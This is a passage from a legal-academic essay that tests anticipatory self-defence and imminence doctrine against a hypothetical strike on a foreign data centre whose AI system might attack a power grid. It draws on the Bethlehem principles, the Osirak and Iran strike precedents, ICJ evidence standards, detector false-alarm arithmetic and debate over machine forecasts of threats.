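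Wright denied that Britain was claiming a right to strike remote threats. He said it was "absolutely not" the government's position that force may be used "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". He also acknowledged that some states legitimately worry about aggressive neighbours abusing the law.

The three endorsements do not make the list binding. Brandis said the Bethlehem principles had quickly acquired "near to doctrinal status", but O'Meara calls them highly controversial and doubts that they represent current customary law. Three states, even powerful ones, are probably too few to create a custom, and other governments' silence does not necessarily mean they agree. Canada and New Zealand took part in talks on imminence with the other three, but when O'Meara was writing in 2022 they had not publicly confirmed that they shared the position.

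The endorsements are mostly about terrorism, but Brandis also discussed cyber operations. Besides the split-second cyber attack, he described two puzzles. In one, a terrorist group has hidden bombs that it can set off from abroad. Its members' telephone chatter generally stops an unknown time before a detonation, and it has just stopped. The other is the Tallinn Manual's logic bomb, whose activation date is unknown. Brandis asked whether these attacks were imminent but declined to answer in the abstract.

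That stops short of applying the factors to a real cyber operation, let alone to an AI system. Australia's 2021 statement on cyber operations repeated his last-window test. The recent operations O'Meara discusses in connection with the factors are drone strikes and air campaigns. He adds that it is unclear whether the three governments would apply the list to an attack by another state. A therefore could not assume that Principle 8 covered the case if B's own army ran the data centre.

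### The data-centre case under the five factors

The table compares what A knows in the original case with what it might know in a much stronger one. In both, a private company in B runs the system.

| Factor | The system "may" attack A's grid | The system has blacked out two of A's cities, and A has intercepted an order to attack the rest on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy | A grave kind of attack, but no date | Favours action as Friday approaches |
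| Probability | Unknown | High |
| Pattern of attacks | None, which counts against action | Favours action |
| Likely scale | Favours action if the blackout would last for weeks | Favours action |
| Other opportunities | Counts against action, since the building will still be there next week | Favours action once no later or less harmful opportunity remains |

In the original case, only the likely scale of the attack clearly favours a strike, and only if A has evidence that the damage would last. The threat is not immediate just because the attack takes five minutes, since that is how long the harm would take to unfold once the attack began. The attack's speed makes it harder for A to wait, but the attack could still be a year away or never come.

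The fifth factor is more complicated than the table suggests. A can expect better opportunities later, perhaps at night when few people are in the building, or after its engineers have worked out how to disable one hall without cutting off a hospital that stores its records in another. Those opportunities help only if the system has not attacked by then. Because A does not know when the attack will come, it cannot tell how long it can safely wait.

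Principle 8's closing sentence barely helps A in the original case, because A already knows the target and roughly what the attack would look like. A does not know when or whether the attack will come, so it needs Wright's broader version, but he was defending that version for use against groups that had attacked before.

Weighing several factors makes a difference in cases between the two columns. Suppose the system has caused two blackouts, and each time it stopped probing A's network hours beforehand. The system has now stopped again. A knows of no attack order or planned date, so under a strict test of timing it would have to wait. Under Principle 8, A could make a serious argument that the next attack is imminent, based on the pattern, the pause in probing and the likely damage together. A would still have to address the footnote on intention and show that B would not or could not step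 in.

### When a huge harm outweighs a small chance

Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor carries or whether any takes priority. O'Meara notes that other scholars have raised the same problem. The problem becomes serious when the possible harm is enormous, because a government may simply multiply the harm by its probability.

Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the system will attack, and that the blackout would kill 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives. A also knows of a bomb plot with an 80 per cent chance of killing 100 people, an expected loss of 80 lives. By this arithmetic, the data centre is about six times as pressing as the bomb plot, although it will almost certainly never attack. By the same arithmetic, striking the data centre would seem worthwhile even if it killed thirty night-shift workers.

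The method sets no clear limit on the use of force. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people gives an expected loss of about 8,000 lives. Anyone who believes that advanced AI carries even that small a risk could cite this calculation to justify bombing any large data centre used to develop it, at any time, which would be preventive self-defence.

Bethlehem's requirement of a "high degree of confidence" does not clearly prevent this. The footnote requires confidence in the conclusion that an attack is imminent, and a government reaches that conclusion by weighing the factors. A government could be highly confident, on excellent evidence, that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent. The footnote on intention is more useful, since A would have to show that someone means to attack. But a government could treat intention as another probability to estimate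 and multiply.

Ranking the factors would solve the problem. A state would first have to show that a particular attack was probable and that someone intended it. It could consider the scale of the harm only after that, when deciding how long it could safely wait and what risks it could take with gentler measures. The 1 per cent case would therefore fail at the first step, however many people might die.

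A drawback of the ranking is that A might have to hold back even if it had good evidence of a 30 per cent chance of losing its grid for a winter. People reasonably take precautions against much smaller risks, such as evacuating a valley when a dam has a small chance of bursting. But an evacuation does not kill anyone in a neighbouring country, and A can take similar precautions with its own grid without proving that an attack is imminent.

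### Imminence as necessity under another name

In a 2013 comment in the journal that had published the principles, Akande and Liefländer observe that necessity, imminence and proportionality are all central to Bethlehem's scheme, but that the exact content of each remains somewhat unclear. The five factors for judging imminence in Principle 8 show why, because they include considerations that bear on other legal questions. The scale of an attack helps to decide whether it is an armed attack at all, the possibility of a better opportunity later bears on whether force is necessary now, and harm to bystanders is normally a matter for other rules.

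According to O'Meara, they would not deny a state the right to act against a highly probable and severe attack just because it is far off in time, if the state will have no later chance to stop it. They also recognise that predictions become less reliable the further away the expected attack is.

The same uncertainty appears in the official statements. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part II* criticises Wright for leaving unclear whether the lawfulness of acting first depends on the imminence of the attack, the immediate necessity of the response, or some combination of the two. Wright called imminence part of the assessment of necessity and summed it up as "is action necessary now?"

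O'Meara concludes that the conditions of imminence and necessity have merged. He borrows the term "contextual imminence" from the legal scholar Christian Henderson for any account that judges imminence by several factors and not by time alone. On such an account, if peaceful means could prevent an attack, the attack is not imminent and force against it is not necessary. Both conditions then depend on whether force is the only reasonable way, at that moment, to stop an attack that the state has identified. The word "imminent" would then add nothing, and O'Meara suggests that lawyers might stop applying it to armed attacks.

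Noam Lubell, whose view O'Meara rejects, treats imminence and necessity as separate requirements. For Lubell, an attack is imminent if it is specific, identifiable and reasonably certain to come in the foreseeable future. Even then, force may be unnecessary because diplomacy would work. Separating the requirements has a practical advantage, because a government must prove both and cannot use a lack of alternatives to make up for weak evidence that an attack is coming.

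O'Meara thinks that merging the conditions still limits when states may use force. He excludes latent threats, meaning dangers that have not yet taken the form of an identified attack, "regardless of the nature or gravity of such threats". He gives two practical reasons. The further off an attack is, the harder it is to show that it is probable. A long wait also leaves time for the attacker to change course, for peaceful measures to work, or for the Security Council to act, which makes it hard for the defender to claim that force is its only option.

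These reasons work well against a government that fears what a rival may do in five years, but they are weaker when the threat is a system that could attack at any moment, because A could claim every night that the attack might start before morning.

O'Meara discusses a similar difficulty with terrorism, using the lawyer Marc Weller's phrase "permanent imminence". In 2015 the Security Council recognised that Islamic State had the capability and intention to carry out further attacks. O'Meara warns that if this is enough to make the next attack imminent for years, necessity would seem to have very little meaning as a limit.

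O'Meara's insistence on a "positively identified" future attack excludes the original data-centre case, because A has identified a system and a target but not an attack. Necessity in the ordinary sense does not supply this condition, since a lack of alternatives does not show that an attack is coming. O'Meara may be right that timing no longer needs its own test. But to keep latent threats excluded, the law must retain part of the old idea of imminence, the requirement of a real attack and not just a possible one.

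## Strikes on facilities before any attack

The closest precedents for bombing a data centre because of what its AI might do are strikes on nuclear facilities because of what they might produce. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. O'Meara gives the feared acquisition of nuclear weapons by a state such as Iran as a classic example of preventive self-defence, which nearly all states reject. The attackers described their actions differently, and their justifications combine three claims:

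- an attack is coming;
- a dangerous capability will soon be impossible to stop;
- an armed conflict is already under way.

Governments often put all three in the same letter, but each needs different proof. A state that is already suffering an armed attack, for example, doesn't have to show that one is imminent.

### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built research reactor near Baghdad. A French technician was among the dead. Five days later, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that the raid was lawful self-defence under Article 51.

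Blum said that Iraq had received 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and would soon receive another 24, which together would be enough for a bomb. He said the Osirak reactor would then start up, by early September at the latest. Bombing it once it was running would cover Baghdad in radioactive fallout, so by his account Israel had only weeks left to destroy it without harming tens of thousands of people. He added that years of diplomacy had failed and that Iraq considered itself to have been at war with Israel since 1948.

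He did not claim that Iraq was about to attack. By his own account, Iraq could not have made nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. His deadline was the date when the reactor would become too dangerous to bomb, years before any nuclear attack.

Other governments were unconvinced. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Britain's ambassador echoed Webster, finding "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense". He also denied that his government was privately relieved by the strike. Uganda argued that months of planning and rehearsal were inconsistent with the Caroline formula. That argument is weak by itself, since a state can rehearse a strike for months and still decide on it at the last minute. China objected that Israel's reasoning would let Israel bomb any factory it imagined to be working against it. At another Council meeting, Ireland called it "deeply worrying"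 that Israel claimed a right to carry out such a strike again.

Much of the debate was about evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had last inspected Iraq's facilities in January. Its director general said the agency had found no breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had agreed not to build nuclear weapons. France said that making plutonium for bombs at Osirak would require radical alterations and tonnes of irradiated material, which would be impossible to hide. France had built the reactor and had a reputation to protect, but Japan also thought Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA.

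The Council adopted *Resolution 487* (UN Security Council, 1981) unanimously on 19 June. It condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it, and found Iraq entitled to redress. It did not impose the sanctions that Iraq and Uganda had requested.

The resolution does not mention self-defence or imminence, and states had different reasons for supporting it. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which is an objection about necessity. The vote is therefore strong evidence that states rejected Israel's justification, but weaker evidence about how close an attack must be before a state may act in self-defence.

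### Al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States said the following year that the building was a reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this and had never declared the site to inspectors. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018 and never sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence. The Council took no action, and few governments condemned the strike.

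Senaratne and Mahingoda, in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, treat Osirak and al-Kibar as applications of Israel's "Begin Doctrine", named after the prime minister who ordered the 1981 raid on Osirak. They argue that the two strikes helped to normalise force against suspected weapons programmes. That may be true politically, but al-Kibar has almost no value as a legal precedent because Israel offered no justification that other states could accept or reject.

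### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began Operation Rising Lion, which hit more than 100 sites, including nuclear facilities, missile factories and command posts, according to L'Orient Today. Foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar set out Israel's justification in a letter that the country's UN ambassador forwarded to the Council (Sa'ar and Danon, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025).

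Sa'ar wrote that Israel was acting to thwart "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks" and called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also implied that a conflict was already under way, recalling that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and had supported armed groups that attacked it.

As evidence of the threat, Sa'ar cited secret Iranian work on nuclear weapons, a plan to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction. An Israeli official, Gilad Noam, told the Council that Iran intended to carry out the threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort*. Sa'ar mentioned "concrete plans" to eliminate Israel but did not identify a particular attack that Iran was about to launch.

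The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In its report to the Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2025), it did not use the word "imminent". It relied mainly on collective self-defence of Israel and described Israel's campaign as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. The American case therefore depended largely on whether Israel had a right to use force. Iran replied in a letter (United Nations, 2025) that this was a "pre-emptive war doctrine" with no standing in law, and cited Resolution 487.

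Most international lawyers who commented thought the strikes unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who found that no Iranian attack was occurring or about to occur on 12 June. A Just Security analysis of the American letter cites the principle that a state's military capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force.

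A few lawyers were more sympathetic, but for different reasons. Michael Schmitt was open to treating Israel's operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, according to Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*. Shany and Cohen thought Israel had not shown that an attack was imminent, but they saw the operation as part of its defence against an ongoing attack, because Iran was substantially involved in what its allied armed groups had done since 7 October 2023.

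### Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. The American operation was called Epic Fury. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) counts nearly nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of its senior military command. Davit Khachatryan, in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, notes that nuclear talks in Geneva had ended two days earlier with an agreement to continue. President Trump also presented regime change as a goal, so Epic Fury is a poor comparison for a strike on a single dangerous facility.

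Shany and Cohen describe how American officials gave several versions of the threat. Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first". Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, though he later retreated from the idea. In that version, Israel, an American ally, would have provoked the attack that the United States was acting to prevent. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

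The formal justification came in a letter to the Security Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). It presents the operation as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. It argues that any assessment of imminence must consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It does not identify an attack that Iran was preparing. By April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, was calling Epic Fury "only the latest round" of the conflict (statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026).

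Israel sent its own letter on 10 March. Meletis (2026) reports that the letter cited Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and the threat to Israel's existence. In *Legal Position* (2026), the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, defended the operation as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

There was less legal support than in 2025. Shany and Cohen point out that a ceasefire had ended the June fighting and that the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made it harder to argue either that an attack was continuing or that a nuclear threat was imminent. Before the operation, Schmitt and two colleagues had concluded that no justification like the one he had considered in 2025 was available. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* notes that Trump had said the June strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.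 That statement is difficult to reconcile with the idea of a last chance to stop the programme eight months later.

According to Middle East Eye, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, tested the strikes against a strict reading of Article 51 and two readings of imminence. One, the last-window reading, requires a prospective attacker to have both the intent and the capability to attack. He thought the strikes appeared unlawful even under this reading, because nobody had shown that Iran intended to attack.

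Governments were less critical of the operation than the lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported its political aims without judging its legality. Spain and Italy rejected the operation, and China and Russia condemned it. France criticised its legality but blamed Iran for the escalation. The African Union condemned both the operation and Iran's response.

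### Three claims in the same letters

The table shows what each attacker argued.

| Strike | An attack is coming | A capability will soon be impossible to stop | A conflict is already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Not claimed | Main argument | Claimed, on the basis of Iraq's own statements |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | No legal argument | No legal argument | No legal argument |
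| Israel on Iran, 2025 | Claimed, but no particular attack identified | Claimed | Implied |
| United States on Iran, 2025 | Not claimed | Feared a nuclear weapon but gave no deadline | Claimed |
| United States on Iran, 2026 | Claimed by Trump; the letter identifies no attack | Secondary argument | Main argument |

The argument about capability uses the language of the last window of opportunity but drops the requirement of a committed attacker. Blum and Sa'ar described the last chance to stop a weapon from existing, but Iraq or Iran would still have had to build the weapon and then decide to use it. Every weapons programme has a last day on which a rival could easily stop it, so a state that had to prove only that this day had come could attack almost any programme. Khachatryan makes the same objection to Epic Fury, arguing that the logic "has no limiting principle".

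The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than it would be for tanks. A few bombs could destroy a country as small as Israel, and once an enemy has them there may be no effective way to stop an attack. Shany and Cohen write that they know of no other modern state that has called for another's destruction so openly and for so long. They also doubt that the threat of nuclear retaliation would have reassured Israel. On this view, the enemy's declared aim takes the place of a decision to attack.

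But the Tallinn experts did not equate hostility and capability with a decision to attack, and in Iran's case even the capability was uncertain. Khachatryan notes that the American director of national intelligence testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Shany and Cohen discuss whether states might excuse an illegal strike as legitimate, or recognise a separate right of self-preservation. These are arguments for going outside the law or changing it, and Shany and Cohen do not claim that the existing law of self-defence covers such a case.

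Claiming that a conflict is already under way avoids the problem of imminence, but the claim often confuses two bodies of law. "Armed conflict" is a term from the law on how states fight, not the law on when they may use force. Two states can be in an armed conflict without either facing an armed attack that it still needs to stop. A critic on Just Security, commenting on Rubinstein's statement, calls the ongoing conflict "a true red herring" for this reason. Algeria and Uganda made a related point in 1981, when they replied to Blum that a state of war brings obligations as well as rights.

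Iran's missile attacks of 2024 were grave enough to be armed attacks, but force used months later is a reprisal unless it stops further attacks. If 47 years of hostility were enough to sustain the right of self-defence, the right would never expire and a ceasefire would not affect it. Shany and Cohen's narrower version of this argument, applied to the June 2025 strikes, is more persuasive because it relies on recent attacks by groups that Iran was still supporting.

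### What support and silence prove

A state's silence can count as acceptance of a new customary rule, but the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that it does so only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The strike on Al-Kibar barely meets those conditions, because Israel said nothing, Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, and other governments could stay quiet without taking a view on the law.

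After Epic Fury, governments did comment, but many avoided the legal question. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister acknowledged that the operation did not comply with international norms but thought it justified for global security. Such support shows that a state can break the rule without losing its allies, but it does not show that those allies think the rule has changed. The Belgian statement suggests that Belgium thinks the rule still applies.

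Australia has formally adopted the last-window test. According to Khachatryan, its prime minister supported the strikes as "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". Under Australia's own test, their legality would have depended on whether Iran was clearly committed to an armed attack. The remark may reflect a looser view of imminence, or simply loyalty to an ally. If more governments repeated it as a statement of law, it would begin to carry legal weight.

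The lack of a Security Council resolution against the United States' strikes is also poor evidence that the Council approved of them, because the United States could have vetoed one. In March 2026 the Council did adopt Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on Arab states and affirmed the right of self-defence against those attacks, as the Center for Israel Education (2026) reports.

Condemnation can also be political. Shany and Cohen observe that some states that condemned Epic Fury had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it began. Still, the 1981 vote carries more weight than the later silences, because Israel had presented a full legal argument and every member of the Council, including Israel's closest ally, voted to condemn the raid. No comparable vote since then has accepted Israel's argument.

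### How far a data centre resembles a reactor

A government wanting to bomb a data centre could borrow Blum's argument about the closing window. Training an AI system may depend on one large site, but afterwards the developer can copy the system's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to other sites. A strike during training might therefore achieve something that a later one could not.

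Work in a data centre is also easier to conceal than work on a nuclear reactor, because the building looks much the same from outside whatever its systems are doing. Syria had to hide a whole reactor building, and France could argue in 1981 that turning Osirak into a plutonium factory would require alterations nobody could miss.

The possibility of copying also weakens the argument for a strike. Developers routinely save copies during training, so the chance to prevent an attack by destroying the facility may have passed before A knows it existed. Destroying the building would still destroy scarce chips, which might delay an attack because a large system needs many of them to run at scale. But if B has a copy of the weights and another suitable data centre, the strike could kill people without preventing the loss of A's power grid.

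A strike on a working data centre would also harm civilians differently. Osirak was not yet operating, and Israel struck late on a Sunday in the hope that the workers had gone home. A data centre's customers rely on it at all hours, and they may include hospitals and banks in countries outside the dispute.

It would also be harder to say what makes the site dangerous. Blum could point to uranium enriched to 93 per cent and to the 36 kilograms that he said would make a bomb. Others disputed what Iraq meant to do with the fuel, but all sides could refer to the same quantities. Governments have not agreed on an amount of computing power or a test score at which an AI system becomes a weapon. Such measures indicate a system's general capability, and a system that is good at finding software flaws may only ever be used to fix them.

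One difference between AI systems and nuclear weapons favours A. Possessing a nuclear weapon is not an imminent attack, mainly because a government must still decide to use it. An AI system might go from being capable of an attack to carrying one out within minutes, without any further human decision. Waiting for clear commitment to an attack would therefore be riskier than it is with a reactor. But the possibility of a sudden attack does not make one likely, and a general-purpose system has far more peaceful uses than a bomb.

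The nuclear cases also involved international inspectors. In 1981 the IAEA's findings helped discredit Israel's case, and in 2025 Sa'ar relied on a decision by the agency's board that Iran was not complying with its obligations. No international agency has a comparable right to inspect data centres, and B breaks no general treaty by training a powerful AI system. A would therefore have no equivalent of the route Japan thought Israel should have taken, which might help it argue that peaceful means were unavailable. But without neutral inspectors, other governments would have to judge A's claim about what was happening inside the building largely on A's own intelligence.

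## Evidence and error when warning is short

A state that strikes first in self-defence has to prove that an attack was coming. If its strike succeeds, the attack never happens, so the state can't use it as evidence, as it could if it had responded after being attacked.

The quality of the evidence can change a strike's legal category. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, force may count as preventive if there is no credible evidence that the other side has both the capacity and the intent to attack. A government without such evidence could therefore strike an hour before it expected an attack and still be engaging in preventive self-defence, which nearly all states reject.

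### "Highly suggestive" evidence in the Oil Platforms case

In the Oil Platforms case, the United States struggled to prove who was behind attacks that had already happened. On 14 April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine in international waters near Bahrain. Four days later American forces destroyed two Iranian oil complexes, Nasr and Salman, in an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The main American evidence against Iran was moored mines from the same area, whose serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian vessel.

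The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) calls the evidence that Iran laid the mine that struck the warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war and both were laying mines, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not establish that it had laid this one. The court accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, but it did not find the evidence sufficient to hold Iran responsible.

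The court also wanted proof about the targets. It was not convinced by the American evidence of military activity on the Reshadat platforms, which American forces had attacked in 1987. It noted that the United States had offered no such evidence for the Nasr and Salman platforms. State A would need to show what the data centre in State B was doing, not just that B was hostile.

Suppose A's engineers trace suspicious traffic on the grid's network to the data centre and find code there that resembles code from an earlier attack. This evidence is roughly equivalent to the matching serial numbers. Hundreds of customers may rent machines in the same building, and someone elsewhere may have hijacked one of those machines. Under the court's approach, A would probably need more evidence.

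In separate opinions, several judges criticised the court's treatment of the evidence. The court also had years to consider the case, while A has a few hours. But the court did not suggest that urgency lowers the standard. Roscini (2026) points out in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for a "measure of discretion".

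### No agreed standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who has to prove a claim, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence they need. After Oil Platforms, it is fairly clear that the state claiming self-defence carries the burden, but the standard is much less clear. Green (2009), in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, finds that an implicit standard was developing through the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, but that the court's 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo made it unclear again.

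*Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the court's decisions. One is the prima facie standard, under which the court accepts one party's evidence if the other fails to rebut it. Another is the preponderance of evidence, which usually means a claim must be more likely true than false.

Scholars have suggested their own standards. Gill and Ducheine think it is unrealistic to hold a state under attack to the standard of a criminal trial. Where the attacker's identity is not obvious, they ask for "reasonably credible and convincing evidence" of its involvement. Hines would allow forcible self-defence against some cyber attacks that cause no physical damage, but only on "clear and convincing evidence". The two phrases are similar, and neither specifies a probability. A government and its critics could therefore disagree in good faith about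 whether the same evidence met either standard.

States also disagree about whether they must disclose their evidence. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, reports that France, Britain and the United States deny any duty to disclose the evidence behind their attributions of cyber operations. The Netherlands says that a state claiming self-defence has a heavy burden of proof. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said that states should substantiate their accusations.

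Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, but secrecy is harder to accept when a state strikes first, because other governments have no sunken ship or blacked-out city to examine. If A bombs the data centre and keeps its evidence secret, they have only A's word that an attack was coming.

Under *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state's decision to defend itself must be reasonable given what the state knew at the time. This is fairer to a government acting under pressure than judging it by information that emerged later. In *Oil Platforms*, however, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had in fact attacked, not whether the United States had reasonably believed so. The two approaches give different results when a belief is reasonable but wrong.

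### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

A government that wants warning of a five-minute attack will probably use software to look for signs of one. Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare.

The following figures are invented. Suppose A monitors one million situations, such as foreign AI systems probing its networks, and one in 1,000 is a real attack in preparation. That makes 1,000 real attacks and 999,000 harmless situations. A's detector catches 95 per cent of the real attacks, which gives 950 correct alarms and 50 missed attacks. The table shows how many of the detector's alarms are correct, depending on how often it wrongly flags a harmless situation.

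| Harmless situations wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

The first detector is 99 per cent accurate, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. If A bombed a site after every alarm, it would hit about ten harmless sites for each real threat. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 real attacks, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of harmless situations.

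The result also depends on how common real attacks are. If A and B were close to war and one situation in ten involved a real attack in preparation, an alarm from the first detector would be right about 91 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to consider earlier attacks and other intelligence. But nobody knows the true rate for attacks by AI systems on power grids, so A could not calculate the last column of the table with any confidence.

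Bethlehem's "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent requires a high degree of confidence. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being correct falls far short of that, and one with a 49 per cent chance is still slightly more likely to be false than true. Either could justify less drastic steps, such as isolating the grid's controls, calling B's government or getting aircraft ready. Even a correct alarm shows only that an attack is being prepared, not that it is imminent.

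A second detector with the same error rates could help a great deal. If its mistakes were independent of the first's, an alarm from both would be right about 90 per cent of the time, even with the 1 per cent rate of false flags. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may use the same sensors or have been trained on the same examples. Checking also takes time, and A can do some of it in six hours but almost none in five minutes.

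These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to cause a false alarm. Roscini warns that an attacker could use false internet addresses, networks of hijacked computers or deepfakes to make an AI system identify the wrong state as the source of an armed attack. A third country that wanted A and B to fight could study the detector and produce the signals that trigger it. Error rates from peacetime tests would be a poor guide to how the detector would perform against such an opponent.

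### The case for letting AI act on distant threats

If humans decide too slowly or predict too poorly, a state might hand some of this work to AI. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard make the unusually bold argument that the law should let embodied AI, meaning AI in a physical machine, authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They call this "pre-emptive", but in O'Meara's terms it is preventive self-defence.

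Grimal and Pollard know that force used years before an attack does not look like a last resort, so they propose that a machine assess necessity in the circumstances it forecasts for the time of the attack. Suppose it forecasts in 2021 that an enemy will attack in 2029. Although eight years remain for diplomacy, the machine could authorise action early if force would be the last resort by 2029 and acting sooner would do less harm. They compare the machine to a chess engine that works out the middle and end of a game before making its opening move.

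The test has three phases. The machine first verifies that there is a viable threat of a grave use of force. It then applies the relocated necessity test. Finally, it checks that the target is a lawful military one and that civilian harm would not be excessive, and it considers how the country could recover afterwards, which the law does not now require of human decision-makers.

They try this on an imaginary island, Europa. Its nuclear-armed rival, Hegemone, has been launching disruptive cyber attacks against it and is massing troops on a neighbouring island, supposedly for an exercise. They consider four responses:

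- Under the present law, Europa would probably act unlawfully if it used force, since it has suffered no armed attack and does not know what Hegemone is planning.
- Europa could run a propaganda campaign to turn Hegemone's citizens or partners against its plans. This would generally not be a use of force.
- Europa's AI could predict an armed attack and start a propaganda campaign intended to make other people use force against Hegemone. Grimal and Pollard call this "self-defense by proxy" and would allow it if it passed their test.
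- The AI could authorise direct force. They ask whether it should be able to do so when no other reasonable course is left, but leave most of that question to the wider debate on autonomous weapons.

They therefore develop their argument more fully for propaganda than for bombing a data centre. They admit that no current machine can predict every outcome, that the real world has far more variables than a chessboard, and that people may be unable to tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. They also foresee AI systems bluffing each other, perhaps too fast for anyone to supervise.

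Grimal and Pollard discuss a false alarm from the 1980s, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty trusted his instincts over the machine. They argue that future law should not be based on the failures of old technology. That is reasonable, but when real attacks are rare, most alarms from even a better detector will be false unless its false alarms become extremely rare too.

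The chess comparison is also misleading for the data-centre case, because both chess players can see the whole board, whereas A cannot see what orders B's officers have given or what the system in the data centre will do next. And a machine that could calculate eight years of moves and countermoves should be able to find a move that avoids the war. Roscini likewise notes that even if an attack were certain, the defender would still have to show necessity.

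### Machine forecasts as evidence

Roscini objects that Grimal and Pollard's approach treats a statistical probability as a certainty. In his view, a government can use AI to consider possible futures, but not to establish with enough certainty which one will happen. He thinks anticipatory self-defence is lawful, if at all, only against an attack that is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives.

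He does see uses for AI within the existing law. It could help a government find responses short of force, estimate whether an attacker will strike again, compare targets, and predict civilian casualties or environmental damage. In the data-centre case, A might use it to check whether cutting one power line would stop the attack, and whether a hospital elsewhere depends on the same building. Such analysis could reduce the harm from a strike or show that A does not need one.

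AI could also make the law more demanding. A state has to consider the information reasonably available to it. If AI can search far more of that information before the state has to decide, a state with such a system may have less excuse for overlooking something.

Some of Roscini's doubts about the technology seem dated. Citing a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, he writes that AI systems cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly, and he doubts that programmers can turn "reasonableness" into code. Current AI models can produce long arguments about whether force is reasonable without anyone writing a rule for it. It matters more whether their judgement is reliable in a situation with almost no precedents.

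Roscini's argument is stronger here, because there have been relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and they differed so much that one may reveal little about the next. A court that uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend can check the predictions against many earlier defendants, but A has no comparable record of AI systems attacking power grids. Roscini also cites Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, which reportedly produced false positives in 10 per cent of cases during testing.

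If the legal test is whether a government's conclusion was reasonable, the government can still use a machine's forecast as evidence. Armed forces already rely on radar to detect missiles they cannot see. But a forecast of what a government or an AI system will decide is harder to check than a radar track, because an operator can compare the track with a second radar and knows what physical object it is supposed to represent.

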